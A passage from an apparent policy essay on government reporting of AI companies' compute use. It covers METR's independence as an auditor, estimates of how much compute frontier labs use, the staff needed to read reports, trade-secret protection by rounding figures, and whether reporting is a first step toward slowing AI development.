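Auditors can give false reassurance too. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The cancelled check on compute supports the last point. But METR has published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic and disclosed that the company had redacted most of its best evidence, which counts against the suspicion that personal ties have made METR lenient. A legal right of access would remedy METR's lack of authority, and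 only a government can grant one.

Reports that cover only some of the world's AI compute can also mislead. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Reports from those five would have missed the rest, including the compute Chinese developers used. The leading developers' share may grow considerably within a few years, which would make their reports more complete.

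### Enough people to read the reports

Compute reports are valuable only if someone analyses them and the answers change a decision about something other than reporting. The United States has only brief experience to judge by, because the order that required the reports lapsed less than a year after the Commerce Department's first survey. That was hardly long enough to build up a series of figures that could reveal a change in efficiency. The department proposed regular reporting in the meantime, but that doesn't show that the answers had changed any other decision.

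If 15 companies, the department's highest estimate, reported every quarter, officials would receive only 60 reports a year. Understanding them properly would take more work. METR's project took about 27 person-weeks at one company, so repeating it each year at 15 would take a little over 400 person-weeks, or about nine full-time staff.

A government can afford nine people, but it may have more trouble hiring nine who understand how companies train frontier models and don't want to work for one of those companies. During the project, a member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. A reporting law should therefore fund specialist staff, or officials may end up relying on the companies to explain their own figures.

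### Trade secrets

Companies have good reason to fear leaks. Competitors could already estimate most of what a list of a company's chips would reveal, but compute figures combined with test results would show how efficient the company is, which competitors would like to know as much as officials would. Anthropic had METR redact evidence that included estimates of algorithmic progress because, it said, it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers.

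Besides the commercial risk, publishing everything could speed up the progress that officials want to understand. If a company learns that a rival has become ten times as efficient, it knows that a large improvement is possible and may redirect its own research to look for it. Jakub Pachocki accepted a similar risk when OpenAI released its loss figures. He wrote that they would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this.

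Confidential reporting, as the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, avoids most of the problem. Confidential files can still leak, so it helps to ask for only as much precision as the purpose requires. Suppose companies round each compute total to the nearest power of two. A tenfold increase between two models would then appear as either 8-fold or 16-fold, and officials could still tell it from a doubling. The public would still have to trust officials' account of the figures, much as it now has to rely on METR's judgment.

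### Reporting as a first step to control

Opponents of AI regulation may suspect that governments will use compute reports to limit what companies do, and some supporters of reporting hope they will. Lifland describes verified disclosures as a first step toward pacing, by which he means deliberately delaying the development of more capable AI.

In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had suggested possible later steps in *How to pace the US frontier*. Companies would have to devote a minimum share of their compute (for example, 70 per cent) to outside customers and another (for example, 25 per cent) to safety work whose code and results they publish. Auditors inside the companies would enforce both. If these are shares of all a company's compute, only 5 per cent would remain for everything else. Anthropic spent less than a third of its compute budget on customers in the first half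 of the year, so it would have to reorganise completely.

The suspicion is therefore reasonable, but reports aren't a necessary step toward control. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could already order companies to slow down with almost no preparation, and that preparation would mainly make the limits more effective and less costly. An alarmed government without good information might order a halt to all work on more capable models, because that is the easiest restriction to enforce. Opponents of strict control could reasonably want officials to know enough to choose a narrower restriction.

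The same information can also weaken the case for control. Figures showing that an apparent acceleration came from one unsustainable increase in compute would give officials a reason to wait. A legislature that wants only information could forbid agencies to use the reports for licensing or compute limits unless a new law allows it. A later legislature could lift that ban, so companies that fear control would still take some risk by supporting even a modest reporting rule.
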